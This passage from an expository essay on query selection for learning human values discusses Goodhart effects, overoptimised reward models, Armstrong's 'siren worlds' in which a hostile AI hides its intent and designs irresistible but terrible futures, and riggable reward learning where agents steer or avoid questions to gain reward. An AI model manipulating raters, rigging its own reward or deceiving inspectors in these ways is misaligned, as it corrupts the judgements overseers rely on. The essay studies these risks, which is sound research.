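| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When an irresistible description wins, its content is about average, because it can win without good content. With 10,000 descriptions, this happens so often that the program does no better on average than it would with ten, even though the winner's score keeps rising as the number of descriptions grows.

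Testing the rater in advance would probably not reveal the danger. Across randomly chosen descriptions, her verdicts correlate with real worth at about 0.89, whether or not the rare descriptions that exploit her weaknesses exist. A test with 1,000 random descriptions would include none of these rare ones nine times out of ten.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the same simple model, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if large errors are common enough (if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher score tends to go with a lower true value among the top-scoring options. An error distribution like that can also make a penalty on unlikely text ineffective. It is an empirical question whether the effects of wording on human judgement have such a tail, and the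 answer may differ between raters.

The illustration is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the program can predict the rater's verdict on anything. A real value model that was trained on nothing like the irresistible description may give it an ordinary score, and the search will then pass over it. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that human evaluators are harder to exploit when training language models, because the training process has access to the reward but not to the evaluators, so a trick that works on the reward must also work on people.

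I think this protects against some weaknesses much better than others. If a single odd phrase sways the rater, a search may never find it. A weakness for happy children is easier to find because it comes in degrees. The model can learn from a mild example that such details raise the score, and the search can then try a stronger one and see from the rater's next score that it worked.

### When the rater notices

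*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early study of overoptimisation with human judges, had a more reassuring result. The study trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained a summariser to score well on the reward model. A penalty kept the summariser close to its starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes such a penalty as typical, because a model that maximises only the learned reward may exploit errors in that reward.

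To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of theirs, using different penalties. Labellers compared the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation made the summaries better. With more optimisation, the labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. Some of the worst summaries were full of tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

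In the formula, e was large for the summaries the optimisation had found. High-reward queries are meant to catch such cases. A query loop would have shown these summaries to the labellers, who would have marked them down, and retraining would have corrected the model.

The experiment could not have detected a large P, however, because it measured quality by the labellers' preferences. A summary that misled both the labellers and the reward model would have counted as a success. Stiennon and colleagues report that something like this happened in an earlier project, where the labellers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The labellers in that project preferred summaries that copied text from the original, and the model learned to copy heavily.

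Stiennon and colleagues responded with two changes. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training, and they worked closely with the labellers, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent. Since they made both changes, it's hard to say which helped. The agreement also shows only that the labellers judged much as the researchers did, and it would be just as high if a certain style misled both groups.

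Another of their tests suggests how a model's errors and people's errors can overlap. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people compared each edited summary with the original. These people preferred the edited version 84.1 per cent of the time, and the largest reward model tested did so 82.8 per cent. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 76.4 per cent for people and 62.6 per cent for the model. The model was more biased towards length than people were, and people's verdicts could correct that excess. But people also did worse on the shortened summaries than overall. They may have had a milder form of the same bias, or shortened summaries may be harder to judge.

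As value models improve, more of the remaining error will be error that people share. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy at predicting labellers' choices by about 1.8 per cent, and that their best model was approaching the accuracy of a single human. A model that predicts verdicts better has a smaller e, so a search against it has fewer absurdities like "pls halp" to find. The search can still find P, which may be what happened in the study by Wen and colleagues, where training led people to accept more wrong answers.

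### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In his 2017 blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways optimisation can break a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed them into simple models in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. The distinctions are useful here because the four problems need different remedies.

The ordinary part of the numerical example is a *regressional* effect. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, so the winner tends to be worse than it looks. Garrabrant considers this the most benign of the four effects and the hardest to avoid. The highest-scoring option is still the best choice, and someone who knows how the error is distributed can discount its score, as the factor of 0.8 does above. In a query loop, that discount requires knowing how much P varies, which the verdicts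 alone don't show.

The irresistible description is an *extremal* effect, in which the search reaches cases so unusual that the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Height generally helps in basketball, but Wadlow's was caused by a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

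Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two types, and both can occur in a query loop. In the first, the measure comes from a model that is accurate only near the data it learned from. The overrated corner of the map is an example, and new labels can correct it. In the second, the relationship between the measure and the thing being measured changes. They give the example of instruments that read too low in winds above the speed they were designed for. A rater's verdicts may likewise follow content closely for ordinary prose but not for prose that a program has selected from millions of candidates. More verdicts from the same rater would not correct this.

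A *causal* effect occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it was measuring. If an honest visitor to the city mentions meeting a child who was excited about moving, that is some evidence about life there, but the same detail is no evidence when a program adds it to a description it is writing. Garrabrant notes that causal effects disappear if one only selects cases with a high score and doesn't intervene to raise it. This is a reason to choose queries from a pool of honest accounts instead of synthesising them. Choosing from a pool doesn't help if a program wrote the accounts, and it doesn't prevent regressional or extremal effects.

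In an *adversarial* effect, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Garrabrant observes that an adversary can use extremal effects, because manipulating a few cases with extreme scores is easier than manipulating all of them. In the illustration, a random pool of 1,000 descriptions has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing an irresistible one. An adversary who knows the rater's weakness can guarantee one by adding a single description. Garrabrant suggests that keeping the measure secret may help against adversaries who are not superintelligent, but a program that searches for queries needs access to the value model's scores.

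*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* tentatively objects that the adversarial category depends on agents, whereas the regressional and extremal categories are statistical. The rater may find this distinction hard to see, because a description that an adversary designed to win her approval could be word for word the same as one that a search found by accident. Writers on AI safety have made a similar comparison between "siren worlds", which a hostile AI designs to look irresistible, and "marketing worlds", which a search can find without any designer.

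## Does anyone have to intend to mislead?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wrote about siren worlds and marketing worlds in a 2014 blog post, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. The post begins with a thought experiment in which an AI does intend to mislead. The AI is hostile to people and has concealed this from them. They let it do nothing but design future worlds and submit them for inspection, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve of a world, the plan goes ahead and works perfectly. Safeguards force the AI to carry out these steps honestly, so it controls only which worlds people see.

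The AI submits a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. Armstrong uses the term "inspection criteria" for everything the inspectors bring to the job, including their values, where they look, how they follow up a first impression and the statistics they use to summarize their findings. A universe is far more complex than all of these criteria, so it has plenty of room for misery where nobody looks.

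Armstrong describes how he might fall for such a world himself. At first it seems complicated and frightening, but something about it seems to deserve a closer look. The longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand what a good life is, and each doubt he has leaves him more confident that the AI knows what he values. Studying the world carefully doesn't protect him, because the AI designed it for someone who would study it carefully.

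The argument then drops the AI, whose only job was to make the first of these premises believable:

1. Some possible worlds pass inspection extremely well and are nevertheless terrible.
2. They are possible whether or not anyone designs them.
3. A search through enough possible worlds will come across some of them.
4. The search selects the world that does best on the inspection criteria.
5. The worlds that do best are mostly ones in which everything serves to impress the inspectors, and few of those are good.

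If all five premises are true, a wide enough search will probably select a bad world even though nobody wanted it to. The fifth is the most doubtful. Armstrong concedes that good worlds may outnumber siren worlds among the top candidates, because a siren world needs both the misery and a way to hide it. He also worries about *marketing worlds*. A marketing world is the one that ranks first when a search looks for whatever wins the inspectors over. Nobody designs it, and it need not contain any hidden evil.

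To show why such a world might be bad, Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score from an outside observer. One has a population of happy people who do as they please, while the other has puppets it can make do anything and appear to feel anything. The second should win, since happy people don't devote their time to convincing an observer that they are happy. Extra layers of inspection don't help much. If an automated check comes before the human one, the search finds a world that passes the check and then wins over the human.

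This argument relies on imagined cases, and nobody has data on how common marketing worlds are. The comments under the post include some good objections to the argument.

### Does the top-ranked world have to be bad?

One commenter asked why a stricter standard should lower the proportion of good worlds. The world that inspectors like best is probably not the best world, but it need not be worse than a typical acceptable one. If inspectors' approval and real worth are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the top-ranked world is on average as good as any other.

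A reply in the thread used made-up frequencies in which one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random search through 10¹⁰² worlds will find about a hundred acceptable ones, with about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of including a siren. A search through 10¹²¹ worlds will find about ten sirens, and one of them will rank first. The proportion of sirens is the same in both searches, but each search keeps only the top-ranked world, so a single siren is enough to change the result.

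The two commenters were partly talking about different things, since one meant a higher standard and the other meant fewer candidates. In the earlier example of city descriptions, one in 10,000 had an irresistible presentation (P = +10) and the rest were ordinary. Suppose a description is acceptable if it scores at least 3. A randomly chosen acceptable description is really worth about 2.6 on average, because only about 3 per cent of the acceptable ones are irresistible. If a search through 10,000 descriptions includes an irresistible one, the winner's average worth is only about 0.3. So the winner can be much worse than a typical acceptable description even when being appealing and being good don't conflict.

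But the illustration also partly supports the sceptic. A search through a million descriptions would find about a hundred irresistible ones. They all get the same +10, so the search picks among them by the quality of the city, and the winner is worth about 2.5. A wider search would do even better. This recovery depends on a limit to how seductive a description can be. If the search can always find a more seductive one, it will keep selecting for seductiveness. So for very wide searches, Armstrong's argument requires either that seductiveness has no limit or that seeming good really conflicts with being good.

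Another commenter thought such a conflict was unlikely, because the things people value tend to go together. A society with few abortions, for example, would probably also have less poverty, fewer sexually transmitted infections and fewer unwanted pregnancies. An AI that has to make a car fast, efficient and durable won't shape it like a brick, even if nobody mentions aerodynamics. Making a world excellent in every listed respect and terrible in all others would take extra work.

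Armstrong replied that resources are finite. Many worlds have a lot of bananas and a lot of apples, but the world with the most bananas possible probably has no apples. The world with the fewest abortions may have no conceptions, or no people. The commenter suggested asking for a low percentage of conceptions ending in abortion, in liberal societies where birth control is freely available. Armstrong thought this missed the point, because a marketing world is optimised for persuading people to choose it, not for any item on their list. Wherever real liberty conflicts with the appearance of liberty, the search selects the appearance. The commenter answered that secret control over everybody is incompatible with liberty, which would surely be on the list. Armstrong then challenged him to define liberty in code.

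The car example is good, but it works because someone can drive the car and measure its speed. A buyer who sees only brochures could easily end up with something useless. A rater who reads about the year 2090 is in the same position, so it doesn't help her much that good things go together in real societies. A description can include a canal and an excited child without the city having to give up any liberty or housing. The only scarce resource these details use is the reader's attention. So for descriptions, the argument doesn't depend on the trade-off that this commenter was questioning.

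The problem looked worse after someone objected that some of the possible worlds might be run by an AI whose makers got its goals almost right. Such worlds could look excellent but be dreadful, and they might be common, because it is easier to get an AI's goals almost right than exactly right. Armstrong's suggested remedies, searching fewer worlds or accepting one that is merely good enough, depend on such worlds being rare.

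### A future to build or a question to ask

A search for queries only has to produce descriptions, and a language model can write millions of them. It therefore avoids a fair objection to Armstrong's scenario. Some commenters doubted that anyone could search through possible futures, because no computer could simulate a universe, let alone compare trillions of them.

The two kinds of search also have different consequences. In Armstrong's scenario, people get the world they approve of, and one mistake is enough to ruin everything. In a query loop, the rater gives Marta's city an 8 and the program adds the 8 to its training data, but nobody builds the city. If developers later discover that the rating was wrong, they can delete it. A description of a horrible city is also a useful query, provided the rater recognises it as horrible.

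But a wrong verdict in a query loop affects more than one city. Suppose the program collects ten verdicts on cities where an agency makes people move house, and four of the ten descriptions contain a story like Marta's that adds 3 points. If the value model can't represent the storytelling, it will attribute the extra points to the policy and overrate compulsory moving by 4 × 3 / 10 = 1.2 points. An agent that uses this model to compare housing policies will make the same mistake in every city it plans, including cities nobody has written a story about.

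The source of the deception can also differ between the two searches. Armstrong's puppets are part of the world itself, so even a complete video of their lives would mislead an observer. The canal is there only to make the text more attractive, and it would not appear in a plainer text. Query search can run into both problems, and rewriting the descriptions in plain language addresses only the second.

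Reading the description may itself do harm. One commenter imagined a procedure in which people inspect each possible future by looking at a predicted image of a random spot on Earth. In one future, the image shows a billboard with a brilliant argument for building an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and instructions for doing so. The inspectors follow the instructions, and the AI then covers the Earth with billboards, which is why the prediction showed one. This could happen even if the inspectors were only deciding which shoelace to tie first. The story is far-fetched, but it requires only that the inspectors look at that future, not that they choose it. In the same way, a query could change a rater's later judgements as well as her verdict on the query itself.

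### When the system gains from the answer

None of the searches so far had anything to gain from a particular answer, but some systems do. Suppose a household robot has to find out whether a guest wants tea or coffee, and half of all guests want tea. The robot gets a reward of 10 for serving tea to a guest who wants it, but only 2 for serving coffee to a guest who wants that, perhaps because its coffee is bad. It can ask "Tea or coffee?", which every guest answers truthfully, or "You'll have some of this lovely fresh tea, won't you?", which leads 90 per cent of guests to choose tea, whatever they want.

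If the robot treats the guest's answer as the final word on what she wants, it should expect the following rewards:

plain question: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

leading question: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

A robot that maximises its expected reward will therefore ask the leading question. People who want coffee say "tea" as often as people who want tea do, so the answer carries no information and half of the guests get the wrong drink.

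The robot's rule for learning from answers creates this motive. Suppose it knew how guests respond to the leading question and treated the answer only as evidence. After hearing "tea", it would still consider both drinks equally likely. Its best option would be to serve tea, with an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 = 5. That is less than 6, so this robot would ask the plain question.

| | Plain question | Leading question |
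|---|---|---|
| Guests who answer "tea" | 50% | 90% |
| Information about what the guest wants | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Expected reward if the answer is final | 6 | 9.2 |
| Expected reward if the answer is only evidence | 6 | 5 |
| Guests who get the drink they want | 100% | 50% |

Armstrong gives a similar example in a 2018 post, *rigging is a form of wireheading*. (*Wireheading* usually means getting reward by interfering with the reward signal instead of doing the job.) In the example, a bot runs an internet forum and gets a reward for letting users into its secret sections if they have the right to enter. The bot checks this by asking for a password, so it can earn more by telling users the password and then asking them for it. The problem, according to Armstrong, is that the bot can affect what it is supposed to find out.

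Whether to say that the robot or the bot intends to mislead anyone is a matter of taste, but what they do differs in practice from an accidental effect. If coffee were worth 10 and tea 2, the robot would switch to a question that leads people to coffee, because its choice of question depends on which answer is worth more to it. A search for disagreement between value models would pick the same queries regardless of how much each answer was worth to the system.

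### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem mathematically. "Online" here means an agent learns what to aim for while pursuing it. The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

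A learning process, which they call ρ, gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not change it. In symbols, there must be some rule η that links environments μ to reward functions, such that

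P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum runs over the possible environments and ξ stands for the agent's initial beliefs about them. On the right-hand side, the history only provides evidence about which environment the agent is in. If no such rule exists, the process is *influenceable*.

A weaker condition is that the agent cannot change what it will learn on average. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if

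Σ P(h | h′, π, ξ) e(h)

has the same value for every policy π the agent might follow, starting from any partial history h′. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The robot's learning process is riggable, because changing the question raises the chance of "tea" from 50 to 90 per cent.

The child's learning process can fall into any of these categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

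| Parents' answers | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favour | uninfluenceable | either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable | the odds are 50–50 with both parents, but when they disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | riggable | the child picks a career by picking a parent |

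An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, since an agent cannot expect honest evidence to push its beliefs in a particular direction. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as the middle row shows. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the agent becomes certain of banking if it asks her and of medicine if it asks him, and no fact about that environment could make both conclusions right.

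However, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Given a large enough set of environments, they can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. The construction can require strange reward functions. In the example with independent parents, the reward function for the environment where both say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. So the theorem doesn't show that an unriggable agent is learning what its designers had in mind.

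A chess example from the same paper shows how badly an unriggable process can go wrong. A coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a 50 per cent chance that its reward will depend on a white victory, which makes the process unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

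A question can also go wrong because of a confusing double negative, so that guests who want tea say "coffee" and guests who want coffee say "tea". If half of the guests want tea, half still say "tea", but every answer is wrong. A developer who compared the overall share of "tea" answers under different wordings would notice the leading question and miss this one.

Riggable learning can even make an agent choose an action that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the mother will answer "banker", the father will answer "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because that gives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. Yet under the reward function for either career, asking the father would have scored one point more. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes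 such a choice if it maximises its expected reward, and that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the child's problem in simulation, on a grid of 12 squares. The agent starts next to a square with money, worth 10 to a banker, and a square with a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one step away and the mother is two. The standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it visits a parent, then treats that parent's answer as final. A comparison agent instead aims for the career the mother would name if it asked her, and the researchers defined her answer as the correct one.

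| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | visits nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | visits the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
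| They agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | visits the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. The second case is more worrying because the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking them so that it can keep giving half its weight to banking. The tea robot would have the same motive with a guest it knows wants coffee, because an honest answer is worth 2 and leaving the matter open is worth 5. A system that gains from certain answers may therefore distort a value model by avoiding some questions, even if every question it asks is fair.

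These experiments confirm the mathematical predictions for an agent that already knows how each parent responds. The parents are fixed rules, so the results don't show how easily a real system could learn which wordings sway people, or how far it could sway them.

### Keeping the reward out of the choice of question

Armstrong and colleagues point out that developers usually train a reward function and optimise for it at different stages. ReQueST works this way. Its search scores each query before the user answers, so the score can't depend on her answer, and the agent that will earn rewards starts work only after the query loop has ended. Even when the search selects queries for high predicted reward, the user's agreement doesn't raise their score.

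A program that chooses questions only by information gain, the measure from the trolley example, would choose the plain question over the leading one. The plain question gains 1 − 0 = 1 bit, while the leading one gains 1 − 1 = 0 bits and leaves the program as uncertain as before. The calculation doesn't include the rewards of 10 and 2, so the program doesn't favor either answer.

However, the leading question scores zero only if the program accounts for the question being leading. A program that treats all answers as equally reliable gives both questions the same score and may pick the leading one by chance. Keeping the task reward out of the choice of question removes the incentive to mislead, but a search can still find misleading queries by accident.

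The separation can also break down without anybody noticing. Suppose developers try several question-writing programs and keep the one whose robot later earns the most reward. If the robot treats answers as final, a program that asks plain questions scores 6 and one that asks leading questions scores 9.2, so the developers keep the second. Each program may have chosen its questions without using the reward, but the developers' selection makes the questions depend on it again. Similarly, an assistant that asks users what they want and then does the task might learn to steer them towards requests that are easy to satisfy, if its training rewards it only for how satisfied they are at the end.

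Complete separation also has a drawback, because a program that ignores the task may ask about things that don't affect the task. In the tea example, letting the reward influence the choice of question is safe if the robot treats answers as evidence and knows how reliable they are. The robot can expect 5 points if it serves tea without asking anything. Asking the plain question first raises this to 6, while asking the leading question leaves it at 5.

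Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent that must pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. But if the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own. The comparison agent in the grid used the same idea, with a visit to the mother as the fixed procedure. The tea robot could aim to serve whichever drink the guest would have chosen if asked "Tea or coffee?", and it would then have no reason to lead her.

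Someone still has to choose the fixed procedure. The comparison agent did well partly because the experimenters had defined the mother's answer as correct. No way of describing a city in 2090 is correct by definition, and if the reference description is slanted, the system will learn the slanted verdict. Armstrong and colleagues add that a designer would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely.

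Treating answers as evidence may have a deeper problem. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an agent can never tell from its observations whether people value the thing a message refers to or the message itself. If a large reward signals that the world is in a satisfactory state, the agent may conclude that people were satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation can prove it wrong. In a query loop, the corresponding mistake would be to think a good future is one that makes raters give high marks. An agent that believed this would have a reason to influence the marks even if it treated them purely as evidence. The argument concerns idealised agents that make plans in the world, and it doesn't show that a program that only picks the most informative next question would have this motive.

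Developers usually want people to be able to modify a learning process while it runs, which also conflicts with the conditions for uninfluenceable learning. Armstrong and colleagues write that such a process will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. But a rater who notices that the questions have become slanted needs to be able to change them.

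## What happened when people had to answer machine-made questions?

In the 1992 experiment mentioned earlier, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum used human raters to try to train a neural network to read handwritten digits. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the attempt failed because the questions were too difficult. A typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered it very inconsistently. The paper adds that this is normal, since psychologists find that people are seldom consistent about exactly where a concept ends.

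### Why a boundary search produces blurs

In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang explain that the program starts with two examples that have different labels, such as images of a 5 and a 7. If the first image changes gradually into the second, the label must switch somewhere along the way. The program finds that point by repeated halving, as in the journey-to-work example.

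A 30-minute journey is halfway between a 20-minute journey and a 40-minute one, and it makes sense as a scenario. But if the program works directly on pixels, the midpoint between images of a 5 and a 7 is a faint 5 with a faint 7 on top of it. Each further question also moves closer to the point where the person's answer changes, so most of the questions fall where she is least sure.

The method had worked well when a computer answered its questions. Baum and Lang tested it on rules computed by another neural network, each made up of dozens of flat dividing surfaces. It learned two of these rules to 99 per cent accuracy in an hour and a half. The usual training method, which cannot ask questions, had reached only 90 per cent on its own training data after 150 hours. The computer's answers were exact even when a question fell very close to a dividing surface.

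A wrong answer near the boundary does little harm to a single search. Suppose the switch comes 48 per cent of the way from the 5 to the 7, and the labeller wrongly calls the middle image a 5. The program then looks only in the second half and ends up at 50 per cent, which is almost right. But to find the slope of a dividing surface, the program needs several such points, and it looks for the others close to the first. A one-millimetre error in one of two points tilts the line through them by about half a degree if they are 10 centimetres apart, but by 27 degrees if they are 2 millimetres apart. Small mistakes about blurs could have ruined the network's rule in this way.

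### Mathematical models of an unsure labeller

The failure led Angluin and colleagues to study what a program can learn when some answers are missing or wrong. They compared a labeller who sometimes says "I don't know" but is otherwise correct with one who always answers but is sometimes wrong. In both cases, an adversary chooses which examples the labeller fails on, up to some limit.

Wrong answers are at least as bad for the program as missing ones. Angluin and colleagues show that if a program can learn a class of rules efficiently from a labeller who makes mistakes, it can also do so from one who admits ignorance. They leave the converse open, but they describe one class of rules for which wrong answers can require vastly more questions. Missing answers may not matter, since it makes no difference what the program calls a blur if people can't tell whether it is a 5 or a 7.

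Most of these results also require someone who, when the program proposes a complete rule, can confirm it or point out a case it gets wrong without ever making a mistake. Nobody could do this reliably for a rule about what makes a good city in 2090.

Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, instead assume that wrong answers and "don't care" answers occur only near the boundary, and that real examples never fall there. They extend Baum's algorithm so that it can still learn a region bounded by two flat surfaces. The assumption is plausible for digits, because people rarely write a character halfway between a 5 and a 7. It is less plausible for values, because real cities have to decide questions such as whether to make households move, and a thoughtful person may be torn over them.

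### Questions that are too hard to answer

Choosing between two normal options can be just as difficult. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the right one. To rule out half of them, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but the user can't see the difference.

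The robot in this example uses *volume removal*, a popular method that picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. With two options, its score works out as

1 − (p₁² + p₂²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the robot assigns to the two answers. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely, for whatever reason. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the user the same movement twice gets this maximum score, although her answer would reveal nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the optimisation usually settles on some other question before it finds this useless one.

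Their solution is to maximise information gain, which they write as

H(q | Q) − E[H(q | w, Q)]

This is the same quantity as in the earlier formula, rearranged around the user's answer q. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what she will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the weights w in her reward function, so it measures how unsure she would be herself. The best question is one that the robot can't predict but the user finds easy.

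| Question | Volume removal score | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same movement twice | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | almost 1 bit | almost 0 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The bottom row assumes that the user picks the speed that suits her better 95 per cent of the time.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants compared movements in two simulations, one of a car and one of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve compared the movements of a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. After every question, they rated how easy it had been to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

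In all three tasks, participants found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier. In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of each simulation, they saw one movement per method, optimised for the preferences that method had learned, and they preferred the one based on information gain. This preference is better evidence than the ratings of ease because it suggests that the robot also learned more from the easier questions.

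Another way to help users is to let them say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues gave simulated users this choice and a minimum difference that they could perceive. At the setting used, simulated users answered "about equal" 46 per cent of the time when two options were equally good. Allowing this answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The human participants did not have this option, so the study doesn't show how often real people would use it.

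The method can only recognise easy questions through its model of the user, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. In that model, a choice is easy when the options differ greatly in reward. This is a reasonable assumption for short robot movements, which contain no text and little else that could sway anyone. With written scenarios, a choice may also feel easy because one option has a better story.

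### Pairs that are too close or too far apart

Nadagouda and colleagues, who warn that people may also struggle to compare very dissimilar items, build both problems into their model of how people answer. They assume that each person has an ideal point, and that the chance of choosing option A over option B is

Φ( (d_B − d_A) / (σ √(d_A² + d_B²)) )

Here d_A and d_B are the squared distances from the ideal to A and B, and σ sets the amount of noise. Φ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50 per cent at zero and approaches 100 per cent for large positive numbers.

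Consider someone whose ideal room temperature is 21 degrees. If σ is 0.3 and Φ is the standard logistic curve, the model predicts the following:

| Choice of temperature | Chance of choosing the one nearer to 21 |
|---|---|
| 19.9 or 20.1 degrees | 71% |
| 19 or 21 degrees | 97% |
| 10 or 30 degrees | 71% |

A freezing room and a stifling one are both so far from her ideal that she has trouble saying which is worse. When the program maximises information gain with this model, it creates pairs of temperatures a moderate distance apart, on either side of its best guess at her ideal. As the guess improves, the two temperatures move closer together.

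This could bring back the problem of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so it gives the same 97 per cent chance that someone whose ideal is 20.1 degrees will choose 20.1 over 19.9, though hardly anyone could feel the difference. Adding a minimum perceivable difference, as Bıyık and colleagues do, would fix this.

The experiments provide little evidence about real people. Nadagouda and colleagues first tested their method on artificial users whose true preferences they knew. They then used stored judgements from one real person who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the method could only choose among existing pairs of summaries. Finally, they tuned a simulated robot. Their main results include no live study in which people answered synthesised questions, so it is unknown whether people would find those questions easier.

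### Easy for people but useless to the model

A question can also be a poor choice because the model cannot learn from the answer. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight ways of choosing examples for visual question answering, where a program answers questions about pictures. One was based on disagreement between several versions of a model. They used five models and four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. Overall, the eight methods did no better than random choice, and they sometimes did worse.

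Karamcheti and colleagues trace the failure to groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer. Some required the model to read words in a picture ("What is the first word on the black car?"), and others needed outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a blanket. The selection methods tended to select these questions because the models were highly uncertain about them. When the researchers removed the hardest groups from the pool, the methods needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

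Most people could easily read a word on a car, so "outlier" here describes the model's difficulty, not the rater's. Only some of the questions would also puzzle a person, such as "What is on the shelf?", which may have several correct answers. Nobody answered questions during the experiment, because the labels came from existing datasets.

Value models could have the same blind spot. Suppose a rater's verdicts depend heavily on whether residents consented to a policy, but the model cannot represent consent. Its predictions will keep failing on scenarios about consent, and a search for scenarios the model is uncertain about may keep selecting them. The model could then learn almost nothing, even if the rater answered every question carefully and correctly.

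### Strange images that people could judge

In one study, people gave useful answers about images that a program had constructed from random noise. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) tested which neural networks recognise handwritten digits most like people do. Good networks agree on nearly all ordinary digits, so the researchers synthesised images on which two networks disagreed as strongly as possible.

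To make an image that network A sees as a 7 and network B sees as a 3, the program maximised

min{ A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }

where A(7) is the probability that network A gives to the presence of a 7, and so on. Suppose A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.85 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 7. The four numbers are then 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.95, and the score is 0.85. Because only the smallest number counts, an image can't score well unless both networks are confident. The program raised this score by gradient ascent, as ReQueST does, and the researchers looked for images that reached at least 0.75.

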